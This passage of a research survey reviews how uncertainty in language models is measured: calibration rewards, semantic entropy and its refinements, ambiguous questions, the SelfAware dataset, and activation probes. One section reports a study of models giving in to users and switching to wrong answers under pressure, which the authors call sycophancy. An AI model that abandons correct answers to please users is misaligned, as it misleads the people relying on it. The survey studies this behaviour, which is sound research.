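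Later results in *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) were less encouraging. Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on factual questions and other kinds of reasoning. On these unfamiliar tasks, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.20 when trained with RLCR, compared with 0.50 when trained with a reward for right answers only. But its AUROC with RLCR was just 0.54, compared with 0.53 for the base model. The earlier results may have been better because the missing paragraphs in the HotpotQA training gave the model more practice at recognising when it lacked information, though the two studies also used different test questions.

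Lee and Lee also found a larger drop in accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.5% on mathematics when trained with a reward for right answers only, and 52.1% when trained with RLCR. The proof that accuracy and calibration don't conflict applies to the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

The paper's own method, RL-ARC, has the model give a second confidence score, for its reasoning. It penalises any gap between the two scores when the answer is right, and also penalises high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This reduced the loss of accuracy and lowered the calibration error further, to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar tasks.

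The extra penalties also change which reported confidence maximizes the expected reward. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the best confidence to report for an answer with a 50% chance of being right is 40%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from lowering an overconfident model's scores. The AUROC on unfamiliar tasks stayed at 0.54, and the Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always reporting the model's average accuracy of 47%.

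The results for the newer Qwen3-8B were better. On unfamiliar tasks, the base model's AUROC was 0.65, and training with a reward only for right answers lowered it to 0.55. AUROC was 0.66 with RLCR and 0.69 with RL-ARC. Calibration error fell from 0.34 in the base model to 0.22 with RLCR and 0.17 with RL-ARC. Compared with the base model, both methods mainly improved the level of confidence and only slightly improved how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

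## Do sampled answers and stated confidence reveal what a language model does not know?

A language model that hasn't learned the answer to a question will often give different answers when asked repeatedly. Researchers can therefore estimate its uncertainty by comparing its answers, even without access to its token probabilities. But answers can also differ because a question has several correct answers, and a model can repeat the same wrong one.

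### Ten answers, grouped by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

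The method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes these judgements.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to one, and compute −Σ P(group) log P(group).

If the model's probabilities are unavailable, semantic entropy can be computed from each group's share of the ten answers, which works about as well. Suppose six answers give G12C and four give G12D, all in different words. The semantic entropy is 0.97 bits, while an entropy computed over the exact wording is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. If all ten gave G12C in different words, the semantic entropy would be zero and the entropy over wording would still be 3.32 bits.

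Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. They withheld the passages that came with some questions because the models made too few mistakes when given them. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over exact wording scored 0.691, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.687, and did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

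One test on longer texts used 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims with high semantic entropy were more likely to be false, and the method beat both P(True) and asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

### Newer models and longer answers

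All of those models are now several generations old. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared such methods on twelve open-weight models that answer questions about images, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting wrong answers, and the cost relative to generating a single answer:

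| Method | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence stated as a number | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Option to reply "UNKNOWN" | 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Highest token entropy in the answer | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
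| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Kernel language entropy uses the same samples as semantic entropy but measures how closely each pair of answers agrees, instead of sorting the answers into groups. It had the best overall average of these methods, though token entropy nearly matched it on short answers with a fifth of the computation. On multiple-choice questions, the ten samples formed only about two groups on average, so semantic entropy had little variation to measure.

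P(True) improved with model size. On long answers from models with at least 26 billion parameters, it had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed the same trend and suggested that P(True) might catch up in more capable models.

None of the methods was good enough for safe use, according to Seifi and colleagues. When at most 20% of the answers given were allowed to be wrong, kernel language entropy let the models answer 46% of the questions on average. The models' average accuracy was 61%, so a method that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have let them answer about 76%.

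### When agreement and disagreement mislead

If a model has learned a popular misconception, all ten sampled answers may repeat it, and their semantic entropy is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't detect such errors.

Post-training can make the problem worse by making a model's answers less varied. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that on most ambiguous questions, instruction-tuned models gave the same answer almost every time. On trivia questions with one right answer, they scored how well semantic entropy ranked questions by the model's error, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5 14B, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B.

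Semantic entropy can also count compatible answers as disagreement. When asked when a television service launched, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century".

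Their method, Logical Graph Uncertainty, adds the probability of each general answer to the more specific answers that imply it, then rescales the totals and computes their entropy. It multiplies the result by 1 plus the share of pairs of specific answers that contradict each other. Here is how it treats three sets of ten answers:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy (bits) | Logical Graph Uncertainty (bits) |
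| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 "in the 1920s", 5 "in the early 20th century" | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 "1920", 4 "1926", 2 "in the 1920s" | 1.52 | 2.00 |
| 1 "1926", 9 "in the 1920s" | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two results are sensible, because the answers in the first row are compatible and the years in the second conflict. The third is questionable because the method counts the nine vague answers as support for 1926, even though a model that gives a year in only one of ten answers may be uncertain about the year.

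The method ranked first on average across four question sets and eight models, with an AUROC up to 7.1% higher than that of semantic entropy. The gains were largest on questions whose sampled answers were logically related. Kernel language entropy also gives partial credit when one answer implies another, which may help explain its good results.

Neither refinement handles questions with several right answers. Tomov and colleagues give the example of naming one princess in the film *Frozen*, where both Elsa and Anna are correct. A model that has learned that both are correct and names each half the time has a semantic entropy of 1 bit, the same as a model that splits its answers evenly between a right answer and a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

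### Two attempts to isolate ignorance

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, which adds an answer to the prompt, repeats the question and measures how much the model's probabilities change. According to Tomov and colleagues, a wrong answer in the prompt should be less likely to change the model's answer if the model has learned the correct one.

Suppose a model asked to name a princess says Elsa and Anna equally often, even after the prompt mentions Anna. Asked where a little-known poet was born, it also gives two possible birthplaces equally often, but after the prompt mentions either one, it gives that answer 90% of the time. Semantic entropy is 1 bit for both questions, but the mutual information between the answer in the prompt and the new answer is zero for the princesses and 0.53 bits for the birthplaces.

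This method resembles that of Johnson and colleagues, but they trained their model on pairs of independent answers, and an ordinary language model is not trained this way. It might repeat an answer only because the text is in its prompt, or keep its own answer for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Tomov and colleagues consider this method's assumptions about how models respond unrealistic.

Another approach removes the ambiguity from the question first. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use the question "Who is the president of this country?", which doesn't name the country. Their method generates several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and gets the model's answers with each one added. It then splits the entropy of the combined answers:

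total entropy = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy after clarification

The formula has the same form as the one for an ensemble of networks, where disagreement between the networks measures epistemic uncertainty. Here, disagreement between the answers to different clarified questions measures ambiguity, which Hou and colleagues call aleatoric. They treat the remaining entropy as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

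Suppose there are two clarifications, the US and France. One model names the right president for each. Another has confused the two presidents and names each half the time, whichever country the question specifies:

| Model | Total (bits) | Due to ambiguity | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows both presidents | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Confuses the two | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Hou and colleagues first tried to imitate an ensemble by giving ChatGPT different examples in its prompt, but the resulting estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were barely higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. They report that using clarifications instead gave accurate estimates on several language tasks.

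Treating the remaining entropy as epistemic uncertainty assumes that aleatoric uncertainty comes only from unclear questions. "Name one princess in *Frozen*" is already clear, so no reasonable clarification would make Elsa or Anna the only right answer. If a model knows both names and gives each half the time, the method would still attribute the whole bit of entropy to ignorance. Hou and colleagues say that their epistemic term departs from the traditional definition, and they focus on measuring ambiguity.

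The method also needs clarifications that cover the question's possible meanings, and language models have had trouble noticing ambiguity. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, say that earlier attempts to detect ambiguous questions by prompting mostly did no better than random guessing.

### A test on questions with several right answers

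Most tests of these methods use questions with a single right answer. Tomov and colleagues tested them on questions with several right answers. They estimated how often a fully informed model should give each answer by counting how often English Wikipedia states each fact. For the *Frozen* question, they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the target distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna.

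They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions. They then defined aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the target distribution p*, and epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from p* to the model's distribution p. By this definition, epistemic uncertainty is the model's actual error, which the methods have to estimate without access to p*.

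Entropy works when a question has only one right answer because high entropy then provably implies a large error. The error in this case is −log p(right answer). If a model splits its answers 60/40, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.6, so the error is at least about 0.74 bits.

If a model is accurate on average, its low-entropy predictions usually have small errors. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of at least 99% on 80% of the questions, and its average log loss over all questions is 0.5 nats. Each confident mistake has a log loss of at least 4.6 nats, so at most 0.5/(4.6 × 0.8), or about 14%, of its confident answers can be wrong.

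Neither argument holds once several answers can be right. For any prediction over K possible answers, the error could be zero, if the prediction matches the target exactly, or at least log K, if the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely. No formula that uses only the model's answer distribution can distinguish these cases.

Tomov and colleagues also argue that disagreement between the networks in an ensemble is an unreliable sign of missing knowledge. If each network is certain of a different answer and all the answers are equally right, the networks disagree as much as possible, yet their average prediction is perfect. This objection is weaker because each network in the example is badly wrong, so their disagreement correctly shows a lack of knowledge. The average is right only because the errors cancel.

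The experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. For each method, the table gives the range of scores across these models. A score is the probability that, of two questions with different errors, the method gives the higher uncertainty to the one with the larger error:

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
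| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Entropy weighted towards relevant words | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement between the three model families | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method did well on TriviaQA but close to chance on MAQA. Scores were somewhat better on AmbigQA than on MAQA, largely due to questions where one answer dominates the target distribution.

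The proof doesn't cover iterative prompting, because the method uses information beyond the answer distribution. Even so, iterative prompting did no better than semantic entropy on ambiguous questions. This failure therefore comes from how these models respond to an answer in the prompt, and a model trained to respond differently might do better. Tomov and colleagues recommend training models to represent their uncertainty and mention Johnson and colleagues' work as one way to do this. They did not test clarification ensembles, because they were interested in ambiguity that no clarification can remove.

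The scores also fell steadily as the questions became more ambiguous. On the most ambiguous ones, many of the methods ranked questions in the wrong order more than half the time. If five answers are equally right, a model that always gives the same one has low entropy but a large error, while a model that gives all five has high entropy and no error.

The problem was worse in larger models. On MAQA, the score of semantic entropy fell from 0.69 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.52 for the 27-billion-parameter version, although on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models often know none of the answers and guess widely, so high entropy still indicates ignorance. Larger models know more of the right answers, so their high entropy more often reflects real ambiguity.

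The target distributions are the weakest part of the test. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, and it may have learned that "Anna" is right too. Yet the scoring rule gives any answer missing from the samples a probability of 0.01, so the model's error is about 0.9 nats. The test therefore counts a preference for one right answer as ignorance of the others. This affects instruction-tuned models most because their answers vary so little. Their larger errors don't show that they have less knowledge.

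This problem doesn't explain the main result, since the base models also scored close to chance on MAQA. When Tomov and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the Wikipedia counts, the scores fell further. The experiment shows that none of these methods can reliably find a model's errors on ambiguous questions, but it is less informative about how much the models know.

Vague questions cause similar problems. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) notes that methods based on outputs often can't distinguish uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to an ambiguous input.

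### Recognising questions without answers

An alternative to comparing many answers is to check whether a model admits that it doesn't know. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) does this with questions that have no definite answer. Dai and colleagues cite this study as motivation for their work on epistemic uncertainty in sequence models.

Yin and colleagues collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. They combined these with 2,337 similar questions that Wikipedia can answer, to make a dataset called SelfAware. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, they found five types:

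| Type | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matter of personal taste | 27% | Whether you would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea |
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Whether we are alone in the universe |
| Philosophical | 23% | How God was born from nothingness |
| Speculation about the future | 15% | What the fastest transport will be in 2050 |
| Too many unknown quantities | 10% | How long money lasts if someone spends "3 or 5" dollars a week |

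A program compared each reply with a list of sentences that express uncertainty, and counted the reply as uncertain if any part was similar enough. The score was F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that got uncertain replies with the share of uncertain replies that were to unanswerable questions. A model that gave an uncertain reply to every question would score 47%.

Yin and colleagues tested 20 models. GPT-4 scored 75.47%, the highest among models given instructions but no examples, while two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. Scores rose with model size and instruction tuning. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt raised the largest GPT-3 model's score by about 28 percentage points. GPT-4 and the volunteers answered only 100 questions each, so a handful of questions could account for the gap between them.

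SelfAware tests whether a model identifies questions that nobody can answer, which is different from detecting gaps in its own knowledge. Even a well-informed model should express uncertainty about whether there is life on other planets, and a question of taste involves no missing knowledge.

The scoring can penalise a model for expressing uncertainty about questions it can't answer. GPT-4 correctly answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions, but any expression of uncertainty about the rest counts as a mistake. On the full dataset, a model with the same accuracy that expressed uncertainty about exactly the unanswerable questions and the answerable ones it couldn't answer would score only about 61%, well below GPT-4's actual score.

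Researchers still use the dataset. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only how often models decline to answer the dataset's unanswerable questions. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on that measure, so researchers also need to test whether the model answers questions it can answer.

In the comparison by Seifi and colleagues, the two methods that rely on a model volunteering its uncertainty tied for the lowest overall AUROC of the six in the table, at 0.60. Asking the model to judge an answer it had already written worked much better. The option to reply "UNKNOWN" was most useful for one-sentence answers. Seifi and colleagues suggest this is because such answers usually depend on a single fact, whereas a long answer contains many claims and a multiple-choice question pushes the model to pick an option.

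### Giving in to the user

A model's uncertainty can also affect how it responds when a user disagrees. When a model gives in to the user, researchers usually attribute this to sycophancy, which models learn when training rewards answers that people like. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty also contributes.

They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, multiple-choice questions with ten options about medicine, economics and business. They measured uncertainty from the entropy of 100 sampled answers to each question, or 50 for GPT-5.4. They then gave the model four of the options, let it choose one, and asked it to consider a new option, which was always wrong. The table shows how often models switched to the new option, depending on whether all the earlier samples had agreed:

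| Questions | Seven-model average, samples agreed | Samples disagreed | GPT-5.4, samples agreed | Samples disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

On average, models switched answers under pressure more often when they were uncertain. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, where it switched 7.0% of the time when its samples agreed and 77.2% when they disagreed. The difference was close to zero in some other cases, such as Olmo 3.1 32B on business questions, where the rates were 4.9% and 4.6%.

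Some of this switching is reasonable, because a user's suggestion can be useful evidence. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to its own answer and 40% to the user's suggestion, and it assigns three times the probability to the user suggesting an option if that option is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the suggestion's probability rises to 67%, so switching is reasonable. If the model had started at 99% for its own answer, the suggestion would reach only 3%, and the model should keep its answer.

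The results partly support the idea behind iterative prompting, since uncertain models are usually easier to sway. But models also switched answers on many questions where all their samples had agreed, and the size of the effect differed greatly between models and subjects. A changed answer is therefore an unreliable sign that a model lacked knowledge.

Models were also generally more likely to switch answers when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. They switched more often when the suggestion was an option they had frequently chosen themselves.

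Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model switches its answer after unanimous samples, and they attribute this to training on human preferences. But they tested only instruction-tuned models, and they acknowledge that isolating the effect of that training would require a comparison with base models. Unanimous samples also don't prove certainty. If GPT-5.4 chose a different option 2% of the time, all 50 samples would still agree in more than a third of cases.

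## Do a language model's activations separate ignorance from noise?

Sampled answers often can't show whether a language model lacks knowledge or a question has several right answers. The model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while making a prediction, might contain more information. In the small networks Shai and colleagues studied, activations distinguished between states of belief even when the next-token predictions were the same.

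Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about that property or something correlated with it. If the probe also works on very different text, it is less likely to depend on quirks of one dataset. As with the small networks, researchers can only tell whether the model uses the information by changing the activations.

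### A larger model as the answer key

Training a probe to separate ignorance from noise requires labelled examples of both. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is unsure of the next word lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" could continue in many ways, and more knowledge would not remove the uncertainty.

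The true probabilities for ordinary text are unknown, so Ahdritz and colleagues use a larger model's predictions instead. If a small model is uncertain about the next token and the larger one is confident, they label the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If both are uncertain, they label it aleatoric. The probe must predict this label from the small model's activations alone.

The task would be too easy without careful selection, because the two models tend to be uncertain in the same places. Some tokens also give the answer away. After a full stop, for example, almost any model is uncertain. The researchers therefore chose their examples in three steps:

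1. Keep only tokens for which the small model's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits.
2. Label a token epistemic if the large model's entropy is below 0.2 bits, and aleatoric if it is within 0.1 bits of the small model's. Discard the rest.
3. Group the examples by the preceding token, and discard some at random until both labels are equally common in each group.

They trained the probes on Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training cutoff, which the larger models were unlikely to have memorised. The table gives the AUROC, here the probability that the probe ranks a random epistemic token above a random aleatoric one. The last three columns test the same probes on other kinds of text:

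| Small and large model | Small model's entropy, Wikipedia | Linear probe, Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Q&A forums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The small model's activations therefore contain much more information about the label than its entropy does, and part of what the probe learned also applies to other kinds of text. However, the test is easier than real use because there is a gap between the two labels. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept the intermediate cases and split them at 1 bit, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell to 0.83.

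A probe could do well here without finding any representation of the model's own ignorance. Every token in the test has high entropy, so the probe only needs to recognise that the text calls for a specific fact. The epistemic tokens tended to be dates, people's names and technical terms, which are often recognisable from the preceding words. In Pythia 1.4B, a probe was useful even on the first layer's activations, although little factual recall is likely to have happened by that layer. Ahdritz and colleagues treat the first-layer result as a loose upper limit on what a probe can achieve from shallow word patterns.

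Such a probe could still help flag likely errors. It would detect which tokens are knowable, and the model's entropy would show that the model had failed to predict them.

### Does a larger model's confidence mark a smaller one's ignorance?

The labels are right only if the larger model is uncertain exactly when the text is unpredictable. There are several ways for this to fail. In each row below, the small model is uncertain:

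| Situation | Large model | Label | Better label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the large model has learned the fact | Confident | Ignorance | Ignorance |
| Many continuations are natural | Uncertain | Noise | Noise |
| Neither model has learned the fact | Uncertain | Noise | Ignorance |
| The large model has memorised an arbitrary passage | Confident | Ignorance | Noise |
| Many continuations are natural, but the small model predicts the wrong ones | Uncertain | Noise | Partly ignorance |

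Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge the errors in the third and fourth rows. With a larger model, the third error should be less common because the model has learned more facts, but the model may also have memorised more text, which would make the fourth more common.

The error in the last row occurs because the method compares entropies rather than predictions. Suppose four words are equally likely to come next, and the small model divides its probability equally among four others. Both distributions have an entropy of 2 bits, so the method labels the small model's uncertainty as noise, even though its prediction is completely wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a label based on the difference between the two distributions, which would catch this error, but they found large-model entropy good enough for accurate classification.

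Probes trained on labels from the 30B model still had an AUROC of 0.87 on labels from the 65B model, so it matters little which of the two provides the labels. But models in the same family share their training data, so none of them can be used to detect facts missing from it.

A direct check would use questions for which the number of right answers is known. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to build a set of such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A question about who wrote a given book has one right answer, while a request for a book by a given author can have many. But they couldn't make the questions varied enough, and the models often didn't respond to them as intended. Their results therefore show that a small model's activations predict a larger model's confidence, which is only an approximate measure of what the small model doesn't know.

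### Testing with a hint

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model and no training. Much like the iterative prompting that Tomov and colleagues tested, it puts a possible answer into the prompt. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, the prompt contains the original text, that token, a marker for the start of a new document and the original text again, in that order. A model that lacks a fact should tend to copy the token it was shown, so its entropy should fall further than when many continuations are natural.

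They first showed that a Transformer can learn this behaviour. They trained a network with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions. Each question started with a bit that showed whether its answer was fixed or redrawn at random every time. After training, the network copied a hint when the answer was fixed, even if the hint was wrong, and ignored the hint when the answer was random.

Ordinary language models behaved this way only to a limited extent. With labels from the 30B model, LLaMA 7B's lowest entropy after a hint had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for its original entropy. For LLaMA 30B, with labels from the 65B model, the AUROCs were 0.61 and 0.55, respectively. In a separate comparison, leaving out the document marker lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. The method failed on Pythia models, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54.

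Training pushed the artificial network strongly to learn the distinction, because the first bit of each question always marked it and copying a hint reduced the loss only for fixed answers. Ordinary text rarely contains such a clear signal.

### Neurons that control confidence

Some neurons directly affect how confident a model's predictions are. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how "entropy neurons" in the last layer do this.

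Just before the output, a Transformer normalises its activation vector by subtracting the mean of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. A final matrix, called the unembedding, then converts the vector into a score for each token. Entropy neurons add to the vector in directions that this matrix maps almost to zero, so they barely change any score directly. But they increase the standard deviation, so the normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector, which shrinks all the differences between scores.

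Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the first scores 3 higher than the second, which gives it a probability of 95%. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, the difference falls to 1.5 and the probability to 82%, so the first token remains the most likely, but by less.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in GPT-2 Small's loss on 25,600 tokens of text. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it. These six neurons therefore act largely through the normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in models from several families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

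They also identified "token frequency neurons", which move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in the training text. Those frequencies are a sensible fallback when the context gives little information. In Pythia 410M, predictions with higher entropy were closer to these frequencies.

When the researchers gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice in a row, its predictions were much more confident on the second copy. Preventing one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first copy reduced the entropy of the predictions on the second copy by up to 70%. The neuron normally limits the model's confidence that the repetition will continue. Its activation fell substantially when the researchers disabled attention heads that detect repetition.

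This kind of caution lowers an overconfident model's average log loss. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased GPT-2's loss when the model's prediction was right but prevented much larger losses when the model was confidently wrong.

These experiments show that the neurons control total entropy, not that they represent epistemic uncertainty. A neuron can change total entropy without carrying any information about how much of it is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. For example, the output should be equally flat for a fair coin and for a coin that is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. A representation of epistemic uncertainty would have to differ between these coins, but an entropy neuron's activation could be the same for both.

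### Directions that predict mistakes

Many probes are trained on simpler labels that record whether the model's answers are right. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 16 question sets covering factual recall, common sense, science, mathematics and programming. Each probe defines a direction in activation space along which the predicted chance of a mistake rises or falls.

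The probes worked on models that had only been pretrained, and the middle layers were usually the most informative. Model size made little difference. With the best layer chosen for each dataset, accuracy averaged 67% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 68% for one with 3 billion and 69% for one with 8 billion. Instruction tuning raised the largest Llama model's average to 73%, but Qwen3-14B averaged 72% with or without it.

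Cohen and colleagues compare these figures with a 50% baseline, which may be too low. If a model gets 70% of the questions in a dataset wrong, a probe that always predicts a mistake is 70% accurate. If a larger model has a different error rate, that difference could also hide a small improvement in the probe's accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues found that the directions for different datasets were nearly perpendicular. A probe trained on one dataset often did no better than chance on another, though probes transferred fairly well between mathematics datasets and between some sets of factual questions. They conclude that models learn several types of uncertainty.

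The failure to transfer is better evidence for this than the angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and if many activations carry the same information, two probes can extract it in different ways. But even the failure to transfer doesn't show that the directions separate ignorance from noise. One probe might detect long arithmetic problems and another obscure names, both of which predict mistakes.

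### Predicting disagreement between answers

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question from a model, calculated their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the model's activations for a single answer. Training the probe requires no answer key, and the trained probe can predict the label without repeated sampling.

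Across models and datasets, the probes predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95. They did almost as well using activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so those activations already contained information about how much the answers would vary.

Probes for Llama 2 7B did very well on biomedical questions, even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because many of these were yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers and therefore low semantic entropy. A probe could score well on them just by recognising the question format.

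In a second experiment, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data contained no such passages. The questions were the same, so the probe must have responded to more than their topic. It could have responded to the presence of a passage rather than its content. Adding an irrelevant passage of the same length would test this.

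The semantic entropy probes also transferred better to new data than probes trained to predict whether an answer was correct. When Kossen and colleagues tested both on a dataset left out of training, the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC 2 to 11 points higher for predicting mistakes, depending on the model and answer length. On familiar datasets, the two did about equally well. Semantic entropy may be easier to read from activations because it depends only on the model's behaviour, while correctness also depends on the outside world.

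However, even a perfect probe for semantic entropy would share its inability to tell a guess from a choice between several right answers.

### Transfer and difficulty in newer tests

Several later papers confirm that probes trained on a model's activations often do poorly on new datasets. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) found this with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that raw activations work well within a benchmark, even with simple probes and few labels, but that more structured features work better on other benchmarks.

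*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined why probes fail on long answers. Probes could partly separate right answers from wrong ones using the activations when their training data matched the test data. The separation weakened when the test dataset was left out of training, and mostly disappeared when the training data came from a different type of task. A new probe trained on the test distribution worked well, so the information was still present, but its relationship to the activations had changed. The severity of the transfer failure also depended heavily on how the researchers scored the correctness of an answer.

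A probe might also succeed by detecting how difficult a question is. In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, a probe that could only tell easy questions from hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.81, even with no information about which hard questions this particular model could answer.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a probe of a model's step-by-step reasoning gave calibrated predictions of whether the final answer would be right. The paper also reports that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem predicted this, so the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that it used anything else. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers to equally difficult problems. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different data for a similar reason.

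*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing ignorance with noise. It creates ignorance artificially, by making a model forget information or by disrupting its network, and trains probes to recognise it. These probes did better than an ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings, while probes trained on ambiguous questions did better in eight. If ignorance and ambiguity looked the same in the activations, the two kinds of training should help about equally. The results suggest a difference, but a gap of three settings could easily be due to chance. Damaging a network may also leave traces that ordinary ignorance doesn't.

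### Features for familiar names

The clearest evidence that a model uses information about its own knowledge comes from questions about people, films, cities and songs. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into combinations of learned features that are often easier to interpret than single neurons. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

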